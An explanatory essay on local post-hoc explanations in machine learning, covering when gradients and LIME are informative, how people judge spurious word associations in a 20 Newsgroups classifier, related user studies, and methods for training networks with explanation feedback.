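All these tests measure whether an explanation matches the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reader may still learn very little from a faithful explanation, and that a single explanation is useful only if the reader already knows that the model is fairly simple.

Their definition starts from the set F of all functions that the reader thinks the model might be. Once she sees the model's output for an input x_0, she can discard every function that gives a different output there, which leaves the set F_predict. The explanation then lets her discard the functions that would have a different explanation at x_0, which leaves the smaller set F_explain.

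Whether an explanation is informative depends on the combinations of outputs that the functions in each set could produce on n random data points. It is informative if, with a probability above zero, F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict. If the two sets almost certainly allow the same combinations, the reader has learned nothing about how the model treats other inputs. An earlier version of the paper compared the sets by their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Any explanation that is informative by that standard is also informative by the current one, but the reverse is not always true.

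A gradient is informative if the reader knows that the model is linear, because the gradient and one output then determine the whole function. It is completely uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable and stays close to some linear function. For example, 2x + 0.001 × sin(5000x) is always within 0.001 of 2x, but its gradient varies between −3 and 7.

To prove this, take any function g in F_predict and any finite sample of points. The sample almost certainly doesn't include x_0, so there is a small gap around x_0 with no sample points. Change g only inside this gap, so that its gradient at x_0 equals the reported gradient. The new function gives the same outputs as g on the whole sample, so the explanation rules out none of those outputs.

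The same argument applies to the set of all differentiable functions, even with a limit on their steepness, and to the set of all polynomials. It also applies to any finite number of explanations, because there is a gap around each explained input.

Gradients become informative if their size has a limit and they can't change too quickly, meaning that for some known number β,

|∇f(x) − ∇f(y)| ≤ β × |x − y| for all x and y.

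The value of β determines how far a reader can trust the gradient. If the gradient for a single feature is 2 and the feature rises by r, the output changes by between 2r − βr²/2 and 2r + βr²/2. With β = 1 and r = 0.1, the change is between 0.195 and 0.205. With β = 100 and the same r, it is between −0.3 and 0.7, so the reader can't tell whether the output rises or falls.

Günther and colleagues similarly prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees if the trees can have any depth, but informative if their depth has a known limit. They do not prove a separate result for LIME. Many of their negative results about gradients extend to explanations computed from the gradient alone, but LIME also uses outputs for inputs further away. Their framework covers tabular data, and they leave text and language models to future work.

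The definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a function as ruled out only if the explanation excludes it with certainty. A reader who thinks a network is unlikely to have a sharp kink at exactly this input can still learn something from the gradient, though she can't be sure of it. Günther and colleagues say they would like to extend the framework to conclusions that hold with high probability. They also accept that uninformative explanations can help with debugging, where a false lead does little harm, and direct their criticism mainly at legal and safety-critical uses.

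In another respect the definition is lenient, because an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region around the input. An informative explanation is therefore not necessarily useful. The function computed by a network with a fixed number of units can bend only a limited number of times, so its gradient may well be informative in this formal sense and still be a poor guide to the effect of deleting a word.

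The results fit what Shah and colleagues found with adversarial training. Günther and colleagues note that robust image networks often have gradients that people can interpret. However, robustness limits how fast the output changes, and their theorem also requires the gradient to change slowly. They recommend reporting the model's stability along with the explanation. For a gradient, it is enough to know that it stays nearly the same in a region around the input. A developer can look for signs of this by computing the gradient at nearby inputs, but a finite number of checks can't guarantee it.

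## How people judge the associations a network has learned

Even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't show whether the network should use the words it lists. In the caption of their main newsgroup figure, Ross and colleagues sort six words by whether the network's associations make sense. They call the links from "church" and "service" to Christianity intuitive, and the links from "13" to Christianity and "edu" to atheism unintuitive. They consider the links from "freedom" to atheism and "friends" to Christianity debatable. This sorting is their own opinion, and checking it requires a different kind of knowledge for each group.

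### What the six judgements rely on

A reader can judge "church" with little more than a knowledge of English. To judge "service", the reader also has to assume that the posts are about church services. The TF-IDF vector would represent the word the same way if it referred to military service or an Internet service. A reader who finds "service" intuitive is therefore relying on an assumption that may have nothing to do with the training posts.

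Judging "edu" requires knowing that it comes from university e-mail addresses. According to scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, classifiers trained on this collection pick up whether the sender is affiliated with a university. A web page about atheism is less likely to repeat its author's university address several times, so the association probably wouldn't hold there. Even among the posts, "edu" is far from decisive, since it appears in both of the longer posts that Ross and colleagues reprint, one from each newsgroup.

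"13" is harder to judge because it could have several origins. It might be a post's length, since Usenet headers give the number of lines. It might also be part of a message identifier, since some of these contain dates and times that the TF-IDF tool splits into separate numbers. Or it could come from a Bible reference. The Catholic post cites "Rom 5:12-16", which the tool turns into "Rom", "12" and "16", and a mention of 1 Corinthians 13 would produce "13" in the same way. If Bible references are the source, the association may be sound and look odd only because the word list omits the context.

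To judge the words "freedom" and "friends", readers fall back on their opinions about believers and atheists. One reader may expect atheists to write about freedom from religion, while another knows that Christians also write a good deal about freedom. "Friends" may fit a reader's picture of Christians as sociable, or remind them of the Quakers, whose formal name is the Religious Society of Friends. Some of these opinions are fair generalisations and others are prejudices. Two readers who agree on all the facts could still judge a word differently if one wants to sort old messages and the other wants to guess strangers' religion from what they write.

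### Why agreement between explanations doesn't help

The gradient and LIME agreed about "edu" as closely as they did about "church". Both methods work from the network and the post, without new posts, correct labels or any information about where people will apply the classifier. If someone retrained the network on posts in which the Christians had most of the university addresses, it would probably learn the opposite sign for "edu", and two faithful methods would agree on the new sign just as closely.

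On Decoy MNIST, input gradients and LIME both highlighted the grey square, which was useless for classifying the test images. Agreement between explanations therefore shows at most that the network uses a feature, not whether it should use it.

Words that people have marked as relevant can't show whether an explanation is faithful. One reason, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, is that an explanation must be able to account for a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. For example, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, and 11 of these are in posts from sci.electronics. The 2018 paper *Evaluating neural network explanation methods* shows an explanation that marks the name as relevant and a human annotator who does not. The paper supports the explanation, because a classifier has probably learned the name as a sign of sci.electronics.

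### Which correlations count as spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and positive film reviews. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so the word alone should leave every label equally probable. They accept that a classifier built only to sort reviews accurately may as well use "amazing", but deny that this shows any understanding of the review.

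They test for such correlations with the statistic

z = (p̂ − p_0) / √(p_0(1 − p_0) / n),

where n is the number of times a word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p_0 is the share expected if the word carried no information. For "Kolstad", p̂ is 11/13 and p_0 is 1/20, since there are twenty groups of about equal size. This gives a z of about 13. The formula is only rough for so few occurrences, but 13 is far above the threshold of about 5 that Gardner and colleagues' settings imply for a vocabulary of 28,000 words.

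"Amplifier" would presumably pass the same test, so the test can't distinguish a surname from a word about electronics. It also flags more words as datasets grow. With two equally common labels and a threshold of 5, a word that occurs 100 times must appear with one label at least 75 per cent of the time to be flagged, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5 per cent. In a large collection of sentence pairs, Gardner and colleagues found strong correlations for "for", "to", "there" and "near", which hardly anyone reading an explanation would find odd.

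By this standard "church" and "edu" are equally spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that some of these correlations are much more dangerous than others. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. In Eisenstein's toy model, the probability that a review mentioning pizza is positive is (1 + α)/2, where α measures how much more the reviewers like pizza than sushi. With α = 0.6 it is 80 per cent. If the reviewers had the opposite taste, α would be negative and a classifier that relied on "pizza" would do worse than one that ignored it, whereas "amazing" would stop predicting positive reviews only if its meaning changed.

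Correlations in the data can't distinguish the two cases, so Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a similar distinction and argues that words that do affect the label are the more common kind in language tasks.

The replacement test gives partly sensible results for the newsgroups. Changing a university address to a company's leaves the writer's argument the same, whereas changing "church" to "school" may alter what the post is about. However, Ross and colleagues' network learned to predict the group to which the writer sent the message, and no later edit changes that group. Whether "church" passes the test therefore depends on whether the classifier is supposed to identify the newsgroup or the writer's position. The value of "Kolstad" as a clue also depends on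 the intended use, since the name is good for sorting other posts from the same months but useless for sorting web pages.

### Choosing between two classifiers

In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether ordinary people can spot associations that will not hold elsewhere. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the same two newsgroups. It relied partly on the word "Posting", which comes from a header line. The word occurs in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those are from alt.atheism. If the training set had the same balance as the whole collection, about half of the atheism posts contained the word and almost none of the Christian ones did.

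The researchers then removed many of the features they judged would not generalise and trained a second version. To test both versions on other text, they collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity.

| Classifier | Newsgroup test posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who chose by test accuracy would pick the wrong classifier. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw explanations of both classifiers alongside the posts and had to say which would do better in the real world. They knew the basics of religion but had no expertise in machine learning. Each person saw six posts, with up to six words listed for each classifier.

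The experiment compared LIME with a greedy method, which deletes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. It also compared posts picked at random with posts picked to cover as many important words as possible. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants. Participants were good at finding the better classifier in all four, and did best with LIME and posts picked for coverage.

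This result is encouraging, but the task suited the participants' intuitions. The cleaned classifier was better because researchers had removed words that looked irrelevant to them, and participants only had to notice the same kind of word. No group chose between the classifiers using the posts alone, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped.

Intuitive words may also be unreliable. The cleaned classifier's accuracy still fell by almost 20 percentage points when it moved from newsgroup posts to web pages. Some odd words may have survived the cleaning, but many sensible-looking words probably also worked less well on the new pages. For example, an atheist site about the separation of church and state would often use "church".

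Ribeiro and colleagues first ran a version of this experiment with simulated users. They added ten artificial features that were misleading in training, and the simulated user recognised every one that appeared in an explanation. A real person cannot be sure whether a feature such as "13" or "friends" is misleading, so the simulation leaves out the hardest part of the task. Madsen and colleagues warn that replacing people with simulated users leads to over-optimistic results.

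### Deleting words

A second experiment asked Mechanical Turk workers to improve the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Each person saw ten posts with ten words listed for each. Ten people did the first round, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately with each person's deletions. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the next fifty, which produced 250 final classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages, which the workers never saw, rose as they deleted words.

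When the posts were picked for coverage, a path through the three rounds removed about 200 words on average. At least half of the users selected 174 of these words, and every user selected 68. If a deletion is debatable when at least one user did not select the word, about two-thirds of the deletions (132 words) were debatable. If it is debatable only when fewer than half selected the word, 13 per cent (26 words) were.

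Both figures are rough because they leave out the words that everyone kept, which presumably included some like "church". People working on different classifiers also saw different explanations, so someone may not have selected a word simply because they never saw it. Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise the high agreement and conclude that users were converging on similar, correct models.

The workers also deleted words very readily. Three rounds of ten posts with ten words each can show at most 300 different words, so a path that removed 200 had deleted at least two-thirds of the words its users saw. They spent 3.6 minutes on a round, or about two seconds per entry, which is enough time to react to a word's meaning but not to investigate where it came from. The rise in accuracy shows that the deletions helped overall, not that each one was right, and some useful words may have been deleted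 along with those from the header lines.

### Wolves and huskies

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided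 by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no group that answered twice without seeing explanations, and being asked the same questions again might have made some students more suspicious. Nearly half had thought of snow before they saw any explanation, so for them the explanations confirmed a guess. The students also judged a classifier that got two of its ten predictions wrong, and a spurious association is hardest to notice when the predictions are right.

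A later husky and wolf test in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) deals with part of this problem. Participants must learn to predict the classifier's answers, which are wrong for half of the examples they see. Someone who only recognises wolves would therefore predict those answers badly, so a good score is better evidence that the person has understood what the classifier uses.

### When nobody knows what to look for

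A developer checking a real model usually doesn't know whether it has a flaw, let alone which one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some learned in advance which spurious signals might be present. The signals were a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

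The next table gives the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a spurious signal. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names. The last method in the table lists the training examples that most influenced the prediction.

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

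Without a warning, no group rejected the flawed classifiers. Explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so "ineffective" is a little harsh, but 3 is the middle of the scale and wouldn't keep a bad model out of use. Even with a warning, only the people who used TCAV rejected the classifiers. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. However, its proposed score evaluates the explanation methods themselves, and an explanation can contain the necessary information without people noticing it.

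These results concern images, and associations learned from text may be easier to judge. A reader who sees "Posting" in a list of words knows which feature to suspect, while a viewer who sees a highlighted patch of background has to work out whether its colour, texture or blur matters. The crowd workers in 2016 found many bad words without being told which to look for, although asking them to delete words strongly hinted that some were bad.

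Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms, where an explanation points to a signal that the model does not use. They scored how closely each explanation resembled one that highlighted only the tag. For the plain gradient on dog breeds, the score was 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a model that didn't. A person looking at these explanations would have little chance of telling which model relied on the tag. The study didn't test LIME.

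### Explanations that match expectations

People also examine an explanation less carefully when they already agree with the prediction. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations had little effect on trust when a system's decisions matched users' expectations. When the decisions violated their expectations, moderately detailed explanations increased trust. If a network makes a correct prediction because of "edu", the explanation matters a great deal because it can reveal the spurious association, but a reader has little reason to study it.

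Prior confidence has a similar effect. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked people to rate answers from a system that searches documents before replying, first without explanations and then with them. Some participants overlooked or dismissed the explanations when they felt sure of their own knowledge. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants who had spent longer on their first choice were significantly less likely to change it after seeing an AI suggestion with an explanation. Written explanations easily convinced participants with no experience of AI, however, and produced as much unwarranted trust as warranted trust.

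The features that persuade people only partly overlap with those that indicate a correct answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured 57 properties of AI-written explanations in a question-answering game, such as length, readability and the use of quotations, and tested how well each predicted whether the answer was correct and whether players would adopt it. Grounding in evidence was among the best predictors of both. In one case, players switched to the correct answer because its explanation cited the text of the question. But the study still found a gap between what predicted correctness and what predicted adoption, and it advises people to look for real understanding in an explanation rather than surface familiarity. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two other 2026 studies in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

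Most of these experiments used sentences written by a language model, which can contain arguments for an answer. A list of entries like "church +0.8" contains no arguments and persuades mainly by looking reasonable. If two explanations of a newsgroup post conflict, readers will tend to prefer the one with "church" at the top, much as the data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study often relied on their intuition.

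The 2025 review cites a survey that found user studies often gave inconsistent results on trust, understanding and how well people perform with AI. The size of these biases for word lists in particular is therefore uncertain.

### How the length of the list changes the verdict

A reader's verdict can also depend on where the list stops. Suppose the ten largest weights for a post are:

| Word | Weight | Word | Weight |
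|---|---|---|---|
| church | 0.20 | service | 0.07 |
| Christ | 0.15 | edu | −0.06 |
| faith | 0.12 | 13 | 0.05 |
| Bible | 0.10 | host | −0.04 |
| friends | 0.08 | lines | 0.03 |

If the list is limited to six words, and the limit doesn't change the weights, it ends at "service" and the classifier looks sensible. If the limit is ten, four of the words look like leftover header text. These four account for only a fifth of the total absolute weight, so a reader who counts odd words will think worse of the classifier than one who adds up their weights. A reader who rejects any model with an odd word on its list would accept many bad models when lists are short, and would reject almost every model when shown the hundred or more words that can pass a gradient cut-off.

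Rare words are a separate difficulty, because a longer list for one post can't reveal a word that occurs only in others. "Posting" occurs in 22 per cent of the training posts, so the chance that at least one of six random posts contains it is 1 − 0.78⁶, or about 77 per cent. For a surname that occurs in 1 per cent of posts, the chance is 6 per cent, and a reader of 100 random posts would still miss it more than a third of the time.

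Picking posts for coverage helps much more with "Posting" than with the surname. Ribeiro and colleagues' method gives each word j the importance

I_j = √(|W_1j| + |W_2j| + …),

where W_ij is the weight of word j in the explanation of post i. It then adds posts one at a time, each time choosing the one whose words add the most importance not yet covered. A word with a weight of 0.15 in 200 posts has an importance of 5.5, while a surname with a weight of 0.4 in five posts has an importance of 1.4. The surname may decide those five predictions and still be among the last words that a reader gets to see.

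The 2025 review describes an experiment with 100 participants in which larger explanations made people slower and less satisfied. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether extra material could persuade people that a biased model was fair and useful. The fullest version of the explanation added histograms of a candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. The additions led people to support the model more than it deserved.

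Making the weights clearer seems to work better. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared charts that stated the model's output and the size and direction of each feature's effect with charts that did not. Stating them raised people's comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations. It also raised their perception of bias by 0.22 and lowered their trust by 0.26, both of which are appropriate when the model is biased.

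## How a doubtful association can be checked

A reader who can't decide whether "freedom" should count towards atheism can look for evidence outside the explanation. The easiest checks need only the training posts or a few more runs of the network, while others need new data or retraining. Ross and colleagues called the association debatable but didn't investigate it, so the figures for "freedom" below are invented.

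### Counting the word by class

A developer can start by counting how many training posts from each newsgroup contain the word. For "Posting", Ribeiro and colleagues found that 99 per cent of the posts containing it came from alt.atheism, and neither newsgroup's subject explains the imbalance. Removing the header lines where the word occurs doesn't fully solve the problem, because the classifier then learns from the names of frequent posters.

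The count is easy only because the explanation has already shown which word to count. Many of the 5,000 words in the vocabulary will have lopsided counts, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that the problem was not evident from the raw data alone.

Suppose "freedom" occurs in 60 of the 1,796 posts, and 42 of these are from alt.atheism. That group supplies 44 per cent of the collection, so about 27 of the 60 would be expected to come from it if the word carried no information. The z statistic that Gardner and colleagues use is about 4 for this excess, but the formula assumes that the posts are independent. If 20 of the 42 come from one person whose signature contains a slogan about freedom, only 22 of the remaining 40 posts are from alt.atheism. The z statistic without that person's posts is 1.3, which chance could easily produce. The developer should therefore count authors as well as posts,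 and read some of the lines in which the word occurs.

Counting how often a word occurs in each group doesn't show how the network uses it. A word split evenly between the groups can still get a large weight, for instance because it often occurs alongside a strongly Christian word and the network uses it to offset that word's effect.

### Editing the word in and out

To find out how much the network depends on "freedom", the developer can delete the word from all 60 posts and classify them again. If the probability of atheism falls by 0.02 on average and no prediction changes, she could reasonably stop there, since even a bad association would do little harm in posts like these. A fall of 0.15 with five changed predictions would justify more work.

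Deleting "freedom" alone may still hide the network's dependence on it if similar words remain, so she should also try deleting it together with words like "liberty" and "free". She can also add "freedom" to posts from soc.religion.christian to see how many of them the network then misclassifies.

These edits can't show whether the network should depend on the word. Deleting "church" would also change predictions, and few people would object to the network depending on that word.

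### Testing on another source

Text from other sources can show whether the association holds outside the newsgroups. Ribeiro and colleagues' 1,638 web pages, half about atheism and half about Christianity, would be suitable. Overall accuracy is not sensitive enough to test a single word. If "freedom" occurs on 5 per cent of the pages, removing it can change overall accuracy by at most about five percentage points, even if the word determines the prediction on all of those pages.

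It is better to look only at the 82 pages that contain "freedom". Suppose 45 of them, or 55 per cent, are about atheism. With so few pages, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The result is compatible with an even split, and it suggests that the association is weaker than in the newsgroup posts, where the figure was 70 per cent. The developer can also run the network on these pages with and without the word. If accuracy rises when she deletes it, the network's use of "freedom" causes more errors than it prevents on these pages.

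A second source can have its own peculiarities. If it contained many pages from one campaign for freedom from religion, it would make the association look sound, for much the same reason that a signature did in the newsgroup posts.

### The loss with a gradient penalty

If the association looks bad, the developer can retrain the network without it, most simply by dropping "freedom" from the vocabulary. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that removing a known spurious feature from the data is simpler and more effective than penalising a model for using it.

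Dropping a word is crude, however, if it is irrelevant only in some posts. Ross and colleagues also point out that human annotations may be imprecise, so they prefer to discourage the use of a feature and leave it in the data. Their training loss is

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ_1 Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ_2 Σ_i θ_i².

Here n runs over the training examples, k over the classes and d over the features. The value y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and p_nk is the network's probability for class k. The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the network gives the correct classes high probabilities.

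The second term contains the annotation A_nd, which is 1 if someone has marked feature d as irrelevant in example n, and 0 if not. Wherever A_nd is 1, the term adds the square of the input gradient, here taken from the log probabilities summed over the classes. Unmarked features add nothing, so an example without annotations affects training as usual. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ_i small.

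For example, suppose a logistic model gives "freedom" a coefficient of −4 and correctly assigns a post to the Christian group with a probability of 0.9. The gradient in the second term is then (1 − 2 × 0.9) × (−4) = 3.2, and its square is about 10. With λ_1 = 1,000, the value in most of the paper's experiments, the penalty is about 10,000, while the cross-entropy for this post is only about 0.1. If the probability stayed at 0.9, the coefficient would have to shrink to a magnitude of about 0.013 for the two terms to be equal.

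A developer can't choose λ_1 by accuracy on held-out posts from the same source, because those posts contain the same misleading association. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ_1 until the first two terms of the loss have similar magnitudes. In their test, being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value outweighed the cross-entropy so much that the network's predictions were no better than chance.

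The training method shrinks gradients for irrelevant features instead of enlarging those for relevant ones, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large its gradient should be.

For the newsgroup classifier, the annotator could mark "freedom" in every post, including posts that don't contain it, since absent words have gradients too. Marking it only where it occurs in a signature is less likely to work. The TF-IDF vector has one number for the word wherever it appears in the post, so the network could treat signatures differently only if other words indicated that "freedom" was in one.

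### Why LIME is harder to put in the loss

LIME's slowness is one obstacle, since 100 training passes through the 1,796 posts would take more than five days with LIME and about a minute and a half with gradients.

The loss must also be differentiable with respect to the network's parameters. An input gradient usually is, so ordinary software can differentiate it again. LIME's weights come from a least-squares fit to the network's outputs. Software could in principle differentiate these weights if the altered copies and the chosen words stayed fixed, but it would have to backpropagate through thousands of runs of the network for each post, and the choice of words changes discontinuously. Unlike the gradient, LIME also needs a rule for altering each kind of input.

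*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduces CAIPI, a method for training with feedback on LIME explanations without putting LIME in the loss. CAIPI shows a user a prediction and its explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation lists an irrelevant word, the user marks that word. CAIPI then adds copies of the example to the training data, with the same label but with the marked word randomised or replaced. This works for any classifier, including those without useful gradients, but it enlarges the training set by several copies for every marked word.

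### Results of the penalty

On Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues marked the grey squares as irrelevant, and test accuracy rose from 55 per cent to 96 per cent, the level the same network reached on ordinary MNIST. On Iris-Cancer, they marked the four flower measurements as irrelevant, and accuracy was then almost the same whether or not the test rows included them. These results are strong because they are based on accuracy on changed test data rather than on how the explanations look.

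On Toy Color, marking the corner pixels got the network to use the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5 per cent of the dataset, when training drew its examples at random. Fifty were enough when every minibatch, the 256 examples used for each update, included annotated ones. With 50 annotated examples among roughly 20,000, about half of all random minibatches would contain none, and the penalty for those minibatches would be zero.

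Annotations can also reduce how much data a network needs. When Ross and colleagues penalised every pixel outside the corners, the network reached 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, instead of almost 10,000 without the penalty. Penalising the corners had the opposite effect on small datasets, probably because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

In all three datasets, Ross and colleagues knew exactly which features were misleading. They report no test with annotated newsgroup posts, where someone would first have to decide whether words like "freedom" are misleading.

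### Find-another-explanation

Ross and colleagues also proposed a method for cases where nobody can say which features are irrelevant. It trains an ordinary network, marks the features with the largest gradients in each example, and trains a second network with a penalty on those. It then adds the second network's largest gradients to the marks and trains a third:

A_0 = 0, A_1 = M(θ_0), A_2 = A_1 ∪ M(θ_1), …

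M(θ) marks the gradient entries that reach the usual 67 per cent cut-off. The process stops when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change. An expert then picks the network with the most sensible explanations.

If a model stays as accurate without a word, it didn't need that association to fit the data. The word may still be informative, as "freedom" could be even if it is redundant because "liberty" and "free" carry the same information. But a developer who distrusts the word can give it up with little loss of accuracy. The automatic version marks "freedom" only if its gradient passes the cut-off, so marking the word by hand is more direct when only one is in doubt.

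On Toy Color, the second network used the top-row rule. The third could use neither rule and did no better than guessing, although by then the penalty was so strong that this accuracy may be misleading. The first network on Iris-Cancer relied heavily on the flower columns, while later ones had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored the ordinary accuracy, but by the last repetition the networks had started to use the grey squares again in some cases.

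On 20 Newsgroups, the most heavily weighted words changed from one network to the next but remained mostly intuitive. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but this is weak evidence with so few posts. Test accuracy was unstable, so the experiment doesn't establish how many of the original associations the classifier could do without.

The method can also miss good alternatives. In the 2018 thesis, Ross gives an example with two features that are both positive in one class and both negative in the other, so either feature alone would be enough to tell the classes apart. The first network learns a diagonal boundary that uses both features, so the method marks both everywhere and never finds the two simpler rules. Ross therefore proposes a version that trains all the networks at the same time.

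### When a small gradient hides a dependence

The penalty applies only to gradients at the training examples, so a network can satisfy it and still depend on the marked feature. Suppose a feature x is always 0 in one class and 1 in the other, and the output is

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

The derivative, 6x − 6x², is zero at both 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero at every training example. Yet changing x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. A similar curve could form between a TF-IDF score of zero and the score that "freedom" usually has in a post. Judging by the gradient, the word would seem to have no effect, but deleting it would change the output.

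*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* demonstrates this problem with a small network on two-dimensional data. It also proves that, for a simpler kind of model, the penalty removes the dependence only if the function is already very smooth. It proposes instead training the network to give the right answer even under the most harmful change to the marked features within set limits.

On the paper's harder version of Decoy MNIST, accuracy was 15.1 per cent with ordinary training, 72.5 per cent with the gradient penalty and about 68 per cent with training on harmful changes. Combining the penalty with training on harmful changes raised it to 96.9 per cent. The penalty made the gradients on the decoy very small, but it also shrank those on the digit. The decoy's gradient was typically still about a quarter the size of the digit's, compared with a twentieth under one form of training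 on harmful changes. A developer who looked only at the decoy's gradient would have overestimated the penalty's success.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for hidden dependence in a language model that judges the sentiment of film reviews. They trained the model so that its explanations would match the words people consider relevant, then explained it with methods not used in the training. When they trained on attention in the top layer, the score for agreement with the human words rose from 35.6 to 78.6 as measured by that attention, but went from 58.5 to 58.4 as measured by one of the independent methods. The model had apparently learned to produce the desired attention pattern while its lower layers used much the same words as before.

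Gradient times input was harder to manipulate because it depends on all the layers. But with the usual mix of losses, its own score rose only from 50.7 to 53.8, so the penalty had largely failed to affect training. When Ferreira and colleagues forced the model to satisfy the penalty, the score reached 81.5 and the independent methods also showed a change. But performance on a different set of film reviews fell from 91.0 to 75.8 on average, with wide variation between runs. They required much more of the model than ignoring one word, so a penalty on "freedom" alone need not reduce performance as much.

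After training with a gradient penalty, the developer should repeat the deletion test. LIME is also more useful than the gradient at this point, because the penalty did not train the network to make LIME's weights small.

### Later ways of training with feedback

Tao and Shokri object that penalising wrong reasons doesn't ensure that a network learns the right ones. They tested the 2017 penalty on small image datasets with 30 networks per setting, and it rarely did better than training on labels alone. In one test, networks were trained on 100 pictures to tell whether a triangle points up or down, then tested on vertical slices of triangles. Average accuracy was 67.3 per cent with labels alone, 60.5 per cent with the penalty and 85.5 per cent with Tao and Shokri's own method.

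That method alternates between two steps. The first trains the whole network on the labels. The second adjusts a single layer so that the network's internal features for a full image resemble those for an image showing only the region an expert highlighted. Keeping the steps separate prevents the two goals from producing conflicting updates to the same parameters. The penalty's poor result is consistent with the 2017 results, because the 2017 datasets contained a strong decoy that the annotations marked exactly.

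Other recent methods give feedback through pairs of examples. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses pairs that differ only in a spurious attribute and corrects the network when its internal evidence differs between the two. For the newsgroup classifier, a pair could be the same post with and without the slogan about freedom. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person sees an image beside an altered version and decides whether to add the altered one to the training data. A control in the experiments makes this decision at random, to check that any improvement comes from the feedback rather than just from the extra images.

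### Equally accurate networks with different reasons

Each of these checks applies to a single trained network, and another with the same accuracy may use different features. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data or the units temporarily switched off during training. They compared explanations, including plain gradients, for pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input, and found that the networks could reach the same prediction from different features. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap between the networks' top features.

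In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), classifiers from separate training runs also agreed on the vast majority of inputs, but their explanations generally agreed little. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which models with nearly identical accuracy assigned opposite signs to the same feature.

How much the explanations vary depends on what changes between the networks. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used six image networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures, and trained ten versions of each. LIME's explanations for versions of the same network had average correlations between 0.76 and 0.88. Agreement between different networks was generally weak, even when they predicted the ratings about equally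 well. The high agreement within each network is partly due to the training method, which kept most of the network fixed and retrained only a small part at its end. Still, this agreement suggests that random noise in LIME was not the main reason for the differences between networks.

*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes a careful way to make such a comparison for text. The study trained 200 copies of a language model with different random seeds, selected copies whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and compared their word-level explanations only on texts that all the selected copies classified the same way.

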